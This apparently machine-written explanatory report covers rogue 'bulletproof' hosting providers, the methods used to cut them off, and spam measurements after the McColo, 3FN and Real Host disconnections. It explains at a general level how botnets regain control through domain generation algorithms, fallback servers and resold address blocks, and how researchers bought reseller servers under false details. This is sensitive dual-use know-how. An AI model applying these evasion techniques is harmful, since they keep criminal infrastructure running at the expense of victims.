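# Takedowns of rogue hosting providers and how quickly illicit activity moved elsewhere

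## How rogue hosts work, and the ways to cut them off

A hosting company rents out servers to run websites and other online services. Most hosting companies remove a customer who uses a server for crime once someone complains. A rogue host knowingly keeps such customers online and ignores the complaints. Its customers use the servers to send spam, spread malware, run phishing pages and control infected computers. This service is sold as bulletproof hosting. *Bulletproof hosting providers*, an explainer for IT staff from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, calls the word "bulletproof" "pure marketing" because these companies are as open to disruption as any other host, and differ in refusing to cooperate. Since the late 2000s, network suppliers, courts and police forces have cut off a number of rogue hosts. A takedown may stop the activity on a host's servers, or the activity may move to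 another host.

The same question now comes up for openly released AI models, because anyone can download one and run it on rented machines, and many small companies sell access to them. A government that wanted one of these models withdrawn would have to deal with those companies one by one, while their customers looked for another provider.

### How a server reaches the internet

A host that rents a server to a criminal supplies the machine, its electricity and its network connection. It also gives the machine an IP address, the number to which other computers send data, from a block of consecutive addresses. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, by Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, traces how these blocks pass down a hierarchy. A global body, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, gives large ranges to five regional registries. The registries give smaller blocks to internet providers and hosting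 companies, which may split them again among customers. A public directory called Whois shows who holds each block, but a provider that passes part of its block to a reseller can choose whether to record this.

Data can reach an internet address only if other networks have a route to it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, which are networks with their own numbers. Each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach through it. A small autonomous system connects directly to only a few others, so it pays one or more larger networks, its upstream providers, to carry its traffic to everyone else. If all of its upstream providers end their contracts, routers elsewhere soon have no path to its addresses, and its servers become unreachable even though they are still running.

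Most services also have a domain name, such as example.com, which the domain name system translates into an address. The customer buys the name from a registrar, a company that may have no connection with the host, and can change the address behind it at any time. A customer who loses a server can therefore rent another in a different country and point the old name at the new address, which brings the service back online for everyone who uses the name.

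### What a botnet needs from a host

A bot is a computer that malware has put under remote control, usually without its owner's knowledge, and a botnet is a group of bots with one operator. The operator sends instructions through a command server, which needs a host that tolerates abuse.

A botnet of 100,000 home computers, each sending one spam message a minute, would send 144 million messages a day. None of this mail passes through the command server, which supplies only the text, the lists of recipients and the signal to start, so one rented machine is enough to run the botnet. If that machine disappears, the bots finish the work they have and stop sending. This is how disconnecting a single hosting company, McColo, could cut spam across the world in 2008.

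The 100,000 computers still carry the malware, though, and the operator's chance of regaining them depends on how the malware finds its server. If it uses a domain name, the operator has to set up a new server and point the name to it. If it uses a fixed address, the operator has to bring that address back online, which works only if the host controls the address block and finds another upstream provider to carry it. Some malware has a fallback if both methods fail. A domain generation algorithm computes new names, for instance from the date. The operator runs the same code and registers one of the day's names, and the bots use that name to find the new server. Later versions of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, produced 50,000 names a day, according to *Beheading Hydras*, by Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues. Other botnets pass instructions from bot to bot and don't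 need a command server.

### Hosts that own their network and hosts that resell

The early rogue hosts had their own address blocks and usually their own autonomous systems. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) calls them "monolithic". CyberBunker, a German host that police raided in 2019, was one. Such hosts are stable but easy to spot because nearly everything on their networks is abusive. Defenders can therefore block all their addresses without harming anyone else, and upstream providers have little excuse for keeping them as customers.

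Many rogue hosts responded to this pressure by renting space on legitimate networks and reselling it. To test how hard this was, Alrwais and colleagues used a false name and address and a working phone number to apply to the reseller programmes of two hosting companies, ColoCrossing and Voxility. Within days they had servers at both. One company checked the phone number by text message, and the other required a call that was mostly a sales pitch. A server with eight IP addresses in the United States cost $79 a month, and one with sixteen in Europe cost $215.

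The resulting business occupies a small part of a legitimate provider's large network, which makes it harder to cut off. The provider may not know what its customer sells. Blocking the provider's whole autonomous system also blocks its innocent customers. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in five other countries, lists this problem first among the limits of such filters. If the provider closes the reseller's account, the reseller still has accounts elsewhere. MaxiDed, a host that police closed in 2018, had no autonomous system of its own and drew its servers from 394 upstream hosting companies (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, *Platforms in Everything*, 2019).

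Renting also makes it easy for a host to move. Alrwais and colleagues bought service from several rogue hosts, and in three cases the host moved them to a different address block after the old addresses appeared on blacklists. They concede that such hosting is not truly bulletproof, since the host eventually has to move its clients. The moves hardly affect a botnet operator whose bots look up a domain name, but a client who needs one address to stay up for years is worse off than on a network like CyberBunker's.

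The scale is hard to measure. Alrwais and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on directory records, domain name data and network reputation scores, then ran it over nine months of address records from 2015 and 2016. It marked 39,000 resold or reassigned blocks as malicious, across 3,200 autonomous systems. They checked 20 of these detections by hand and found one error. But the classifier detected only 55% of the blocks on an archived list of known spammers, and they had tuned it to avoid false alarms even if it missed more cases, so the true number may well be higher. Fifty networks held more than half of the marked blocks, which suggests that pressure on a few dozen companies would reach much of the trade, at least until the resellers moved on.

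According to CISA, a rogue host with its own network can get a new autonomous system number from a registry in two to five business days and move its address blocks to that number, after which any filter based on the old number fails.

### Five ways to cut off a host or its customers

**Upstream disconnection.** The host's upstream providers end their contracts with it, often after researchers or journalists have published evidence. They don't need a court order, and all of the host's customers lose their connections at once, including those no investigator has identified. But the host keeps its machines, data, staff and address blocks, and can look for another upstream provider. Its customers keep their domain names and bots. Nadji and colleagues point out that when a botnet reaches its command server through a domain name, the threat resumes as soon as the operator has a new host. The method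 is weaker still against a reseller, because the upstream provider serves many other customers and will not disconnect itself.

**Court order.** According to CISA, rogue hosts do not respond in good faith to subpoenas and court orders, and some demand onerous paperwork before they will consider a takedown request. An effective order therefore usually binds someone else, such as the upstream provider or the data centre's owner. A US court shut down the host 3FN this way in 2009. Such an order cuts the host's connection and stops companies in that country that comply with it from selling the host a new one. It has no force abroad, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that rogue hosts often place their infrastructure in countries with lenient or no cybercrime laws. In a civil case, the people who ran the host also remain free to start again.

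**Police seizure.** Police take the servers, along with the customer records and any data that customers had not copied elsewhere. In late 2011 they seized the servers behind DNSChanger, malware that had changed the settings of more than 300,000 computers so that they looked up domain names on the gang's machines and landed on false websites. Seizure is slow to prepare and needs a cooperative police force where the servers are. It leaves the malware on victims' computers, and customers with backups can rebuild on another host. Arrests can prevent that by removing the people who know how to rebuild. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen et al., 2021) describes a Moscow operation in November 2015 against the operators of Dyre, a program that stole banking details. Malicious downloads fell suddenly worldwide at the same time, though the timing alone does not establish that the operation was the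 cause.

**Domain seizure with a sinkhole.** Registrars or registries transfer the botnet's domain names to defenders, who point them at a sinkhole, a server that records each bot's connection and sends it no commands. The operator loses control of the bots wherever the command server is, and the defenders can count them. The host and its other customers are unaffected. The method fails if the defenders miss a name or the operator gets names back. After defenders took the names of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, its operators bribed a registrar to return them. Against Conficker, a working group had to reconstruct the algorithm that generated its domain names and register all 50,000 names every day before the operator could. Nadji and colleagues analysed 45 active botnets and judged that action on domain names alone could disable 42 of them. This forecast is based on the malware's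 code and past traffic, and it assumes complete lists of names, which the defenders lacked in some of the takedowns they reviewed.

**Financial sanctions.** A government freezes the host's assets within its reach and forbids its own citizens and companies to do business with it. The host can lose its banks, payment services and law-abiding suppliers, but its servers don't immediately go offline. The United States sanctioned the host Aeza Group on 1 July 2025, and the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* lists two affiliated companies and four of its leaders as also sanctioned. By November, Aeza had a new director and was keeping its infrastructure running through Hypercore, a new front company based in Britain, a U.S. ally, Cybersecurity Dive reported when the United States and Britain sanctioned both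 the director and the company. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), a British police official predicts that sanctions on another host, Media Land, will inhibit criminals' ability to plan and launch their schemes. The agency took part in the action, and the prediction is not supported by a count of attacks.

Police and companies often combine these methods, since each on its own leaves the criminals something to rebuild with. In December 2015, they used a sinkhole and seizures together against the Dorkbot botnet. Ife and colleagues warn that a partial takedown can make matters worse, because operators still at large may revive the botnet in a more resilient form.

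### Measuring what a takedown achieved

Four measures are useful for comparing takedowns. The initial drop is the percentage by which a measured activity, such as spam, falls just after the takedown. Recovery time is how long the activity takes to return to its earlier level. Displacement is the activity's move to another host, network, country or method. Re-hosting time is how long an operator takes to get a service running on a new host after losing the old one. Alrwais and colleagues needed a few days to open reseller accounts, which suggests roughly how quickly an operator with a copy of the data and a domain name can re-host.

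News reports usually give the initial drop, which by itself is a poor measure of the harm prevented. Suppose two botnets each send 100 million spam messages a day, and a takedown cuts both to 30 million overnight. Botnet A's operator has backups and steadily restores the old volume in 10 days, while botnet B's operator has to rebuild and takes 120 days.

| Days after the takedown | Botnet A, million messages a day | Botnet B, million messages a day |
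|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 65 | 33 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 60 | 100 | 65 |
| 120 | 100 | 100 |

The initial drop is 70% in both cases. The number of messages prevented is the area between the old level and the recovery curve. If volume climbs back steadily, that area is a triangle, equal to half the initial daily drop multiplied by the recovery time. For A this gives ½ × 70 million × 10 days, or 350 million messages, about three and a half days of normal traffic. For B it gives 4.2 billion, twelve times as many. The shape of the curve also matters. If B had stayed at 30 million messages a day for all 120 days and then returned to its old level at once, the takedown would have prevented 8.4 billion messages with the same initial drop and recovery time.

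The calculation assumes that spam would have stayed at 100 million a day without the takedown. If it would have risen instead, the takedown prevented more spam than the triangle represents, and its effect lasted beyond the day spam returned to its old level. A full recovery doesn't prove displacement either, because a rival gang may have taken over the business from an operator who gave up. To show that the same operation moved, an investigator has to trace its domain names, customers or malware from the old host to the new one.

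## Spam counts after McColo was disconnected in 2008

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California. Its customers ran fake pharmacies, sites with images of child sexual abuse and the command servers of several of the largest botnets of the time. On 11 November 2008 both of its upstream providers cut it off, and by most counts the world's spam fell by half or more within a day. Several email-filtering companies could compare their daily totals of blocked messages from the weeks before and after the cut. Their estimates of the drop differ widely, mainly because they counted at different points in the filtering process, but they agree much more closely that the recovery took about four months.

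### Atrivo, then McColo

Less than two months earlier, another Californian host, Atrivo, also known as Intercage, had lost its connection. A paper by security researchers had estimated that 78% of the domains and mail servers on its network were hostile. Its upstream provider, Pacific Internet Exchange, disconnected it on 20 September 2008. On a mailing list for network engineers, Thomas (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, quotes a message in which Intercage's head, Emil Kacperski, blamed pressure from the much larger network NTT. The mail-filtering company MessageLabs measured an 8% fall in spam, according to a Vnunet news report reposted in *Intercage Demise Causes Spam Levels to Fall* (djtechnocrat, 2008). *Botnet Operators Likely to Change Tactics in Wake of McColo, Intercage* (Prince, 2008) reported that the fall lasted only a few days and that by the end of October spam made up the same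 proportion of email as in September.

Atrivo and its customers had quickly found new connections. Ferguson (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, warned the engineers' list within a day that many of Atrivo's address blocks had already moved to other networks. By 23 September Atrivo was back online through another provider, UnitedLayer, according to Wall and Ferguson (2008), in *YAY! Re*. Some of its customers went to McColo. *The Return of Warezov* (Stewart, 2008), by a malware researcher at the security company SecureWorks, describes how the Warezov botnet's command servers moved there. *Another one bytes the dust*, a commentary by Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam-sending addresses, adds that many of the command servers at McColo had started out at Atrivo. Atrivo's disconnection had therefore made McColo a bigger target.

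Stewart predicted in mid-October that cutting off McColo would halve the world's spam until the botnet operators found new hosting, "which wouldn't be long". He did not want it cut off, arguing that if the bad hosts disappeared, criminals would run everything from infected home computers, making the activity harder to block. McColo answered complaints about a command server by moving the server to another address on its own network, so defenders at least knew where to look.

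Brian Krebs, who wrote the *Washington Post*'s Security Fix blog, had by then investigated McColo for four months, according to eWeek's *Notorious Spam-Linked Web Hosting Service Goes Offline*. He showed his evidence, some of it from SecureWorks and other security researchers, to McColo's two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both withdrew their service without any court involvement. Spamhaus and others had complained about McColo for several years without result, and Spamhaus concluded that only a concerted effort that included the press could dislodge such a host.

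*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that six major botnets lost their command servers. Lists of the botnets at McColo differ: Stewart's October list included Cutwail, which later turned out to have suffered little, while MediaBUZZ (2010) left it out and named Asprox and Bobax. Both lists include the three most important botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock. The filtering company Marshal8e6 estimated that these three had sent nearly 70% of all spam just before the disconnection, according to *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008). Atrivo had never hosted such a concentration of large botnets, which largely explains why its loss cut spam by 8% and McColo's cut it by far more.

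### Seven weeks of mail at one British provider

Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studied the incoming email of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, both individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. His data run from 6 October to 24 November 2008, covering five full weeks before the disconnection and almost two after it. Non-spam email stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so a general fall in email cannot explain the change in spam.

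Spam dropped sharply from the night McColo went offline. Daily totals had varied widely before then, which Clayton takes as a sign that a few very large senders produced much of the spam. With those senders gone, the totals varied much less.

The provider filtered mail in stages, and Clayton could see how much each stage caught. The first stage used tests that needed little computing power. It rejected mail from machines that broke the technical rules for sending it, and from addresses on a Spamhaus list of home and office connections that shouldn't be sending mail directly. It also asked unfamiliar senders to try again later, which many spam programs never do. Mail that passed went to a content filter, which examined the message itself and needed more computing power. Clayton asked whether the takedown had removed mainly the spam that was easy to block.

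His results are mixed. The early tests caught between 32% and 56% of each day's spam before the cut, and a steady 43% or so afterwards. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), a short account of the study, reports that most of the drop came at the early stages and that the reduction at the content filter was much smaller. The percentages support this only weakly, because 43% is close to the middle of the earlier range. If a typical day before the cut was also near the middle, the content filter's load fell by about the same proportion as the total. The clearer change was in the extreme days, since much of the variation before the cut had come from spam that the early tests could stop.

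Two of the simple tests showed a much larger fall than this. One, which the provider ran for only a few customers, rejected mail addressed to people who did not exist. It rejected 900,000 messages on some days before the cut and about 50,000 a day afterwards. That 94% fall compares the busiest days before with ordinary days after, so the average fell by less. Clayton attributes the change to the disabling of the botnets, which implies that they had sent most of this mail. Their operators probably used lists full of guessed or abandoned addresses, and had little reason to clean them because sending from hundreds of thousands of other people's computers cost almost nothing. A mail administrator commenting on Schneier's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* (2008) wrote that his logs still showed attempts to reach bogus addresses he had first seen ten years before.

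The other test rejected mail from blacklisted senders. The amount of spam it caught also fell by a larger percentage than total spam, although only data from the first half of November is usable because the provider applied the test to only a few customers and was adjusting it at the time. Blacklists work best against known infected computers, which made up McColo's botnets. Clayton concluded that people who relied on blacklists alone would have seen a smaller percentage drop in the spam that got through than people who used a content filter.

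Clayton's study covers one provider in one country, and its data end 13 days after McColo was disconnected, so it documents the fall in spam but not the recovery.

### Why estimates ran from 5% to 90%

In the days after McColo was disconnected, published estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%, according to Spamhaus, which itself saw a decline of about 60%. Spamhaus counted all delivery attempts, including messages that a blocklist would refuse. It suggested that the low estimates came from companies that counted only the mail that got past a blocklist. Since blocklists already stopped most botnet mail, these companies' counts had included little of it before the disconnection.

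In an invented example, senders attempt to deliver 1,000 spam messages, 900 from bots and 100 from other sources, and the takedown removes 600 of the bots' messages. A blocklist stops nearly all bot mail and, for simplicity, none of the rest. Attempted spam falls by 60%, but the amount that gets past the blocklist barely changes.

| What the company counts | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
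| All delivery attempts | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| Mail that passes a blocklist stopping 95% of bot mail | 145 | 115 | 21% |
| Mail that passes a blocklist stopping 99% of bot mail | 109 | 103 | 6% |

Disconnecting McColo reduced spam by 60% measured at one point in the process and by 6% at another. Both figures are correct. The first measures the fall in what the botnets sent, and the second is closer to the fall people saw in their inboxes. Spamhaus advised anyone whose delivered spam had fallen by more than 30% to start filtering connections, because it said such a large drop meant that too much botnet mail had been getting through. Spamhaus publishes blocklists used for this filtering and so had an interest in this explanation, but Clayton's data from a separate source also show blocklists catching proportionately less spam after the disconnection.

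The explanation accounts for the low estimates better than the high ones. An estimate near 90% could come from a count made up mostly of mail from McColo's botnets, as Clayton's count of mail to non-existent addresses probably was. The baseline also affects the estimate. If daily totals were as erratic as those at Clayton's provider, a company that compared 12 November with an unusually heavy day would have found a much larger drop than one that used the October average.

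IronPort, Cisco's email security arm, saw McColo's connection go down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time, but its reported figures for the drop in spam varied. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) quotes IronPort researchers on a fall of more than 40%, while Linux Pro Magazine's *Silicon Valley Spam-Slinger Knocked out Cold* reports that IronPort announced a fall of up to 75%. Both articles date the statement to the day after the disconnection. The figures could both be right if 75% was the largest drop and 40% was a cautious minimum. Marshal8e6 and Google, whose Postini service filtered mail for businesses, each measured a 70% fall. Most of the estimates with a named source therefore lie between 40% and 75%, and Spamhaus's 60% is a reasonable middle value for delivery attempts.

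### How the spam came back

Schneier reported on 17 November that IronPort expected spam to recover in about a week. Recovery had taken only days after Atrivo was disconnected. McColo first tried to return on 15 November, four days after it was disconnected, by buying a connection from a bandwidth reseller that linked it to the San Jose site of Telia, a Swedish network. Telia received complaints and cancelled the route within hours.

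McColo's hours back online through Telia were enough to save part of Rustock. Most of Rustock's bots looked for their command server at fixed addresses inside McColo's network and had no other instructions for finding it. Once those addresses stopped working, Stewart thought the operators might never recover the bots, according to Computerwoche's *Hosting firm takedown bags 500,000 bots*. The Telia connection made the addresses work again. Keizer (2008) reported in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* that Rustock's operators used it to tell some of the bots to take their orders from a server in Russia. Those bots no longer needed McColo when Telia cut the connection.

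Srizbi had a better fallback. When a Srizbi bot could not reach its server, it ran a domain generation algorithm and tried the resulting names one after another. Accounts differ on the details. Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented* describes four new names a day, while Keizer quotes the security company FireEye on a three-day cycle. On 18 November FireEye (2008) reported seeing more than 450,000 internet addresses trying to reach Srizbi's disconnected servers at McColo. The number of infected computers may have been different, since a home connection can change its address and several computers can share one.

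FireEye's researchers had taken the malware apart and could run the same algorithm. For about two weeks they registered the names before the operators could, a couple of hundred in all. FireEye had to buy every name, because the operators needed only one that it had missed, and it stopped when it could no longer afford to continue. The operators registered the next set of names, and late on Tuesday 25 November bots began to connect to new command servers in Estonia, which sent them an updated version of the malware and then a spam template in Russian.

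Srizbi's control servers were at Starline Web Services, a very small provider in Tallinn, according to Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet*. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reported that Starline cut them off after about 13 hours, during which some 100,000 infected machines could have connected. It is unclear how many did, since many were probably switched off. A FireEye researcher believed the Russian template was a test and that an English one would have followed if the servers had stayed up. Another server, in Frankfurt, was still in contact with part of the botnet, and researchers were trying to have it shut down.

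Within two weeks of losing McColo, Srizbi's operators had new domain names and servers and a working update, but they still failed to get the botnet back. In January 2009 Stewart (2009) wrote that it had not recovered and perhaps never would. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*, a study of the mailing software that Srizbi ran, links its decline to the McColo shutdown and the February 2009 edition of Microsoft's tool for removing malware from Windows computers.

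Spam still began to rise about two weeks after McColo was disconnected, according to Martin (2008), *Spam levels bounce back*. Filtering companies disagreed about the size of the rebound, as they had about the drop. IronPort put spam at less than half its old level, and MessageLabs put it at about two-thirds. Mega-D's operators needed about three weeks to set up new command servers and reconnect their bots, according to Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown*. By then Rustock had gone quiet again, but by January it was back among the biggest spam botnets, with an estimated 130,000 machines.

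Part of the recovery came from botnets that had never depended on McColo. Stewart explains that most spammers rent a botnet from its operator through a simple web page, so when theirs went down, they could rent another the same day. Cutwail's output rose soon after the cut, and Xarvester, a minor botnet at the start of 2008, was among the biggest senders by January 2009. Stewart infers the migration from this timing and his knowledge of the business; he did not track individual customers. But it would explain how total spam could climb while Srizbi, the largest botnet, stayed down. Much of the displacement was from one botnet to another that already had its own hosting.

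DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, compared spam senders before and after the shutdown using a security company's reputation data, which rate internet addresses by whether they send spam. The number of active spammers had fallen, and 87% of the regions that sent spam saw some reduction. McColo was based in one Californian city but had controlled infected computers nearly everywhere, so its loss had effects nearly everywhere. Yet the volume of spam had recovered to its old level, so the remaining spammers must have been sending more on average, which is what one would expect if customers had moved to the surviving botnets. The researchers also report that the number of sources identified as spammers kept rising. This is compatible with fewer active spammers if the number is a running total that includes senders that had stopped.

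Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March, when the seven-day average returned to its level before the disconnection. Recovery therefore took about 18 weeks, compared with a few days for Atrivo. SpamCop, a separate service that collects reports of spam, also showed a rebound, according to Computerworld's *Spam recovers from knockout blow*. Google suspected that spammers were also rebuilding their botnets to withstand another disconnection.

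McColo found a new connection in only four days, and Srizbi had new servers in two weeks. The operators were therefore held back by having to regain or replace their bots, not by having to rent servers. Spamhaus had predicted that the gangs would need to infect many new machines with malware that did not look for McColo, which takes longer than signing a hosting contract.

### How much spam the disconnection prevented

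The triangle calculation used above for two invented botnets also gives an estimate for McColo. Take Spamhaus's 60% drop and a recovery that closes the gap in a straight line over 18 weeks:

½ × 60% × 18 weeks = 5.4 weeks of spam at the earlier rate.

In other words, over those 18 weeks the botnets sent about as much as they would have sent in 12.6 normal weeks.

The straight-line estimate assumes that spam fell to its lowest point at once and immediately began rising by the same amount each week. According to Martin, the rise began only after two weeks, which would make the prevented volume larger. MessageLabs estimated that spam was at two-thirds of its old level after about two weeks, which would make the prevented volume smaller. Spam might also have grown by a constant percentage each week, with small gains at first and large ones at the end. The table applies each possibility to the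 same 60% drop and 18-week recovery.

| Path of the recovery | Weeks of earlier spam prevented |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the first day | 5.4 |
| No recovery for two weeks, then a straight line | 6.0 |
| The same percentage growth every week | 6.2 |
| Two-thirds of the old level after two weeks, then a straight line | 3.6 |

Google's two reports offer a partial check on the straight-line estimate, but they disagree. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam dated 26 January, gives a 70% drop followed by a 156% rise. If the rise is measured from the low point, spam had by then reached 77% of its old level, compared with 72% on a straight line from a 70% drop. But the March report gives average growth of 1.2% a day over the first quarter. Compounding that rate back from the March recovery puts late January at only about half the old level. The January figure may have used a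 different low point, or the March average may not describe steady growth. The straight line lies between the two estimates, which is a fair reason to use it but doesn't prove that it is right.

All of these figures also assume that without the takedown spam would have stayed at its early November level. Google's data support this for the weeks just before the cut, when spam was roughly constant, but give less support for the winter. In the first quarter of 2008 spam grew by about 1% a day, and the same growth in early 2009 would have doubled it by the middle of March. Spam that had returned to its November level would then have been only half of what spammers would have sent without the takedown. Daily counts from a single event cannot show whether that growth would have happened. The later studies that Ife and colleagues review use regression models to try to separate the effect of a takedown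 from other influences on spam.

The 5.4 weeks refer to delivery attempts, most of which a good filter would have stopped anyway. In the invented example above, a mail system whose blocklist stopped 95% of bot mail saw a drop of 21%. Over the same 18 weeks, that equals about 1.9 weeks of the spam that used to get past the blocklist. For a blocklist that stopped 99%, the figure is about half a week. People behind weak filters gained the most from the disconnection. Some others noticed no reduction at any point, including one reader of Schneier's blog who still received three pages of spam a day.

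## Spam counts after a court shut 3FN in 2009

In June 2009 a US court ordered the disconnection of 3FN, another rogue host with servers in San Jose. Its customers included the operators of Cutwail, which had become the top source of spam after McColo's disconnection crippled rival botnets. Estimates of the drop in total spam ranged from barely visible to 30%, and Cutwail was sending again within days. Security companies said it recovered quickly because botnet operators had learned from McColo's disconnection not to depend on a single host. Spam counts after the 3FN shutdown and two later disconnections support only part of that explanation.

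### The case against 3FN

3FN was the trading name of Pricewert LLC, a shell company registered in Oregon, with an address in Belize and staff in Ukraine and Estonia. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against it on 1 June 2009. The FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2009) describes how Sean Zadig, a NASA investigator, traced break-ins on NASA computers to McColo's servers. He copied several of the servers under a search warrant and found logs of instant messages in Russian. In one conversation, 3FN's head of programming discussed running a botnet for a customer who claimed to have 200,000 infected computers.

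These logs were legally important. The FTC can act against "unfair" business practices, meaning those that cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. But Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their customers publish. The FTC argued that 3FN had lost this protection by taking part in its customers' crimes. The FTC would probably have had a weaker case against a host that had only ignored complaints.

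The Shadowserver Foundation, a group of security researchers, searched its records from January 2008 to early May 2009 and found 4,576 different malicious programs that used 3FN's machines as command servers. The number of botnets was certainly much smaller, because criminals repackage the same program many times to get it past antivirus software. Spamhaus reported 17 addresses at 3FN that held command servers between November 2008 and March 2009. 3FN replied that it had taken them down, but Shadowserver's records showed at least five still running.

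Judge Ronald Whyte granted a restraining order on 2 June without hearing from 3FN, accepting that a warning would give the company time to move its customers' malware elsewhere. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required 3FN's data centres and upstream providers to disconnect its machines, lock out its staff and suspend its addresses without telling the company. By most accounts, 3FN went offline on 4 June. The order left it no chance to come back briefly, as McColo had.

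The shutdown also took lawful customers' sites offline. Ramasastry's *The FTC Goes to Court to Ban a Rogue Web Host* (2009) reports that more than 15,000 websites went down. Within two weeks, over 20 customers had written to the court to ask for their data, and one said he was losing thousands of dollars a day. The court's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009) put an independent firm in charge of the servers, with instructions to return lawful data and withhold the rest. The court's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010) reports that the receiver had handled 59 claims by January 2010, and that only three claimants were still without their data. The number of lawful sites remains unknown, since some owners probably had backups and the judge suspected that language barriers kept others from coming forward.

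Pricewert never answered the complaint. The FTC asked for $2.16 million, its estimate of everything the company had earned from hosting in at least six years, or at most $360,000 a year. The judge refused to award that without better evidence. In April 2010, his *Order Appointing Liquidating Receiver and Entering Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* set the sum at $1.08 million, half the request. It also permanently banned Pricewert from hosting malware, botnet servers and similar material, and required the receiver to wipe and sell the servers. The FTC may have collected far less than the judgment, because the receiver's costs came first and the receiver's account was already about $31,000 short in October 2009.

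### How far total spam fell

Google's *Q2 2009 Spam Trends* (2009) reports a 30% drop in spam after the 3FN shutdown and a 70% drop after McColo's. Both figures come from the same filters, so they give the best comparison of the two events. Marshal8e6 measured a 15% drop, mainly from the Cutwail botnet, which many researchers called Pushdo. The Mega-D botnet also sent less spam, while Rustock sent as much as before, according to HITB's *3FN shutdown tied to drop in spam from Pushdo botnet* (2009). Softpedia's *Drop in global spam levels not so significant* (2009) reports that Sophos, an antivirus company, noticed a small decline but could not yet distinguish it from normal daily and weekly swings.

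Cutwail's share of spam sets a rough ceiling on the drop. MessageLabs estimated that Cutwail sent up to 35% of all spam in May 2009, according to Help Net Security's *FTC shuts down Cutwail botnet but it makes a comeback*. If other botnets kept sending at the same rate, the 30% drop Google reported would mean that Cutwail's output fell by about 86%, and the 15% drop Marshal8e6 reported would mean a fall of about 43%. The two reports may differ partly because Marshal8e6 gave a figure for the week, which would include normal days before the disconnection.

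Estimates of the recovery differ even more. By 9 June spam was back to its normal level of about 90% of all email, according to Marshal8e6's figures in SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam*. But when most email is spam, that share changes little even if the amount of spam falls noticeably. A 15% drop in spam would lower a 90% share only to about 88% if the amount of genuine email stayed the same. The same problem affects MessageLabs' finding, in The Register's *Spam levels bounce back after botnet takedown*, that spam made up an unchanged 90.4% of email in June. MessageLabs also measured this after rejecting mail from known bad senders, which understates a fall in botnet mail.

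Google, which measured spam volume, reported that by 1 July spam had climbed 14% from its low point. That put spam at 80% or 84% of its old level, depending on whether Google meant 14% of the low or 14 percentage points, so it had regained between a third and a half of its loss in four weeks. At that rate, full recovery would have taken eight to twelve weeks, and the triangle calculation would give about nine to twelve days' worth of spam prevented. The same method gives about six weeks' worth for McColo, using Google's figures. Marshal8e6 reported a 15% drop and a return to normal in five days, which gives less than half a day's worth for 3FN.

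At a forum in Nairobi in March 2010, the FTC (2010) presented slides on the case that described a "significant but temporary" drop in spam and called such shutdowns "a temporary fix". The slides also described the effect as difficult to measure precisely. They carry a notice that they may not represent the Commission's views, so this is strictly a staff assessment.

### How fast Cutwail came back

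The most detailed record of the Cutwail botnet is Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009). It shows the mail received by one large spam trap, a set of unused addresses that receive only spam. A detection system called the CBL recognised mail from individual botnets and counted two versions of Cutwail separately. Spam from the newer version, which sent more, collapsed at once and stopped completely for two periods of over eight hours each. By 9 June, five days after the disconnection, it was back to about a quarter of its old volume, apparently because the operators had set up command servers at other providers. Spam from the older version never stopped completely, but its volume showed no recovery.

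SecureWorks counted bots instead of messages. Softpedia reports that the company had been tracking more than 400,000 computers sending spam for Cutwail, and that only about 150,000 were still active after 3FN went offline.

MessageLabs reported a much faster recovery. According to The Register, it found Cutwail at one-third of its original level after a few hours. Its anti-spam specialist Matt Sergeant later told eWeek that the disruption had lasted two days and that Cutwail was then fully operational. This conflicts with Spamhaus's count, which put Cutwail at a quarter of its original level on the fifth day. That count came from one trap, which may have received an unrepresentative part of the botnet's mail. According to InternetNews' *Botnet Blight*, MessageLabs attributed 45.8% of all spam in June to Cutwail, more than in May. That share is hard to explain if the botnet had stayed at a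 quarter of its strength for weeks, so it must have recovered during the month, but these counts do not show whether that took two days or two weeks.

### Real Host and Troyak

Real Host, a company in Riga, also hosted command servers for Cutwail. The Swedish telecoms company TeliaSonera disconnected it on 1 August 2009 (Meagher, 2009, *Latvian botnet host canned*). Over the next 48 hours, MessageLabs saw total spam drop by as much as 38% and Cutwail's output by as much as 90% (Veritas, *Latvian ISP closure dents Cutwail botnet*). Cutwail was back within 48 hours (Muncaster, 2009, *MessageLabs spots resilient new breed of botnets*), and total spam returned to its normal level within a few days (Virus Bulletin, 2009, *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels*).

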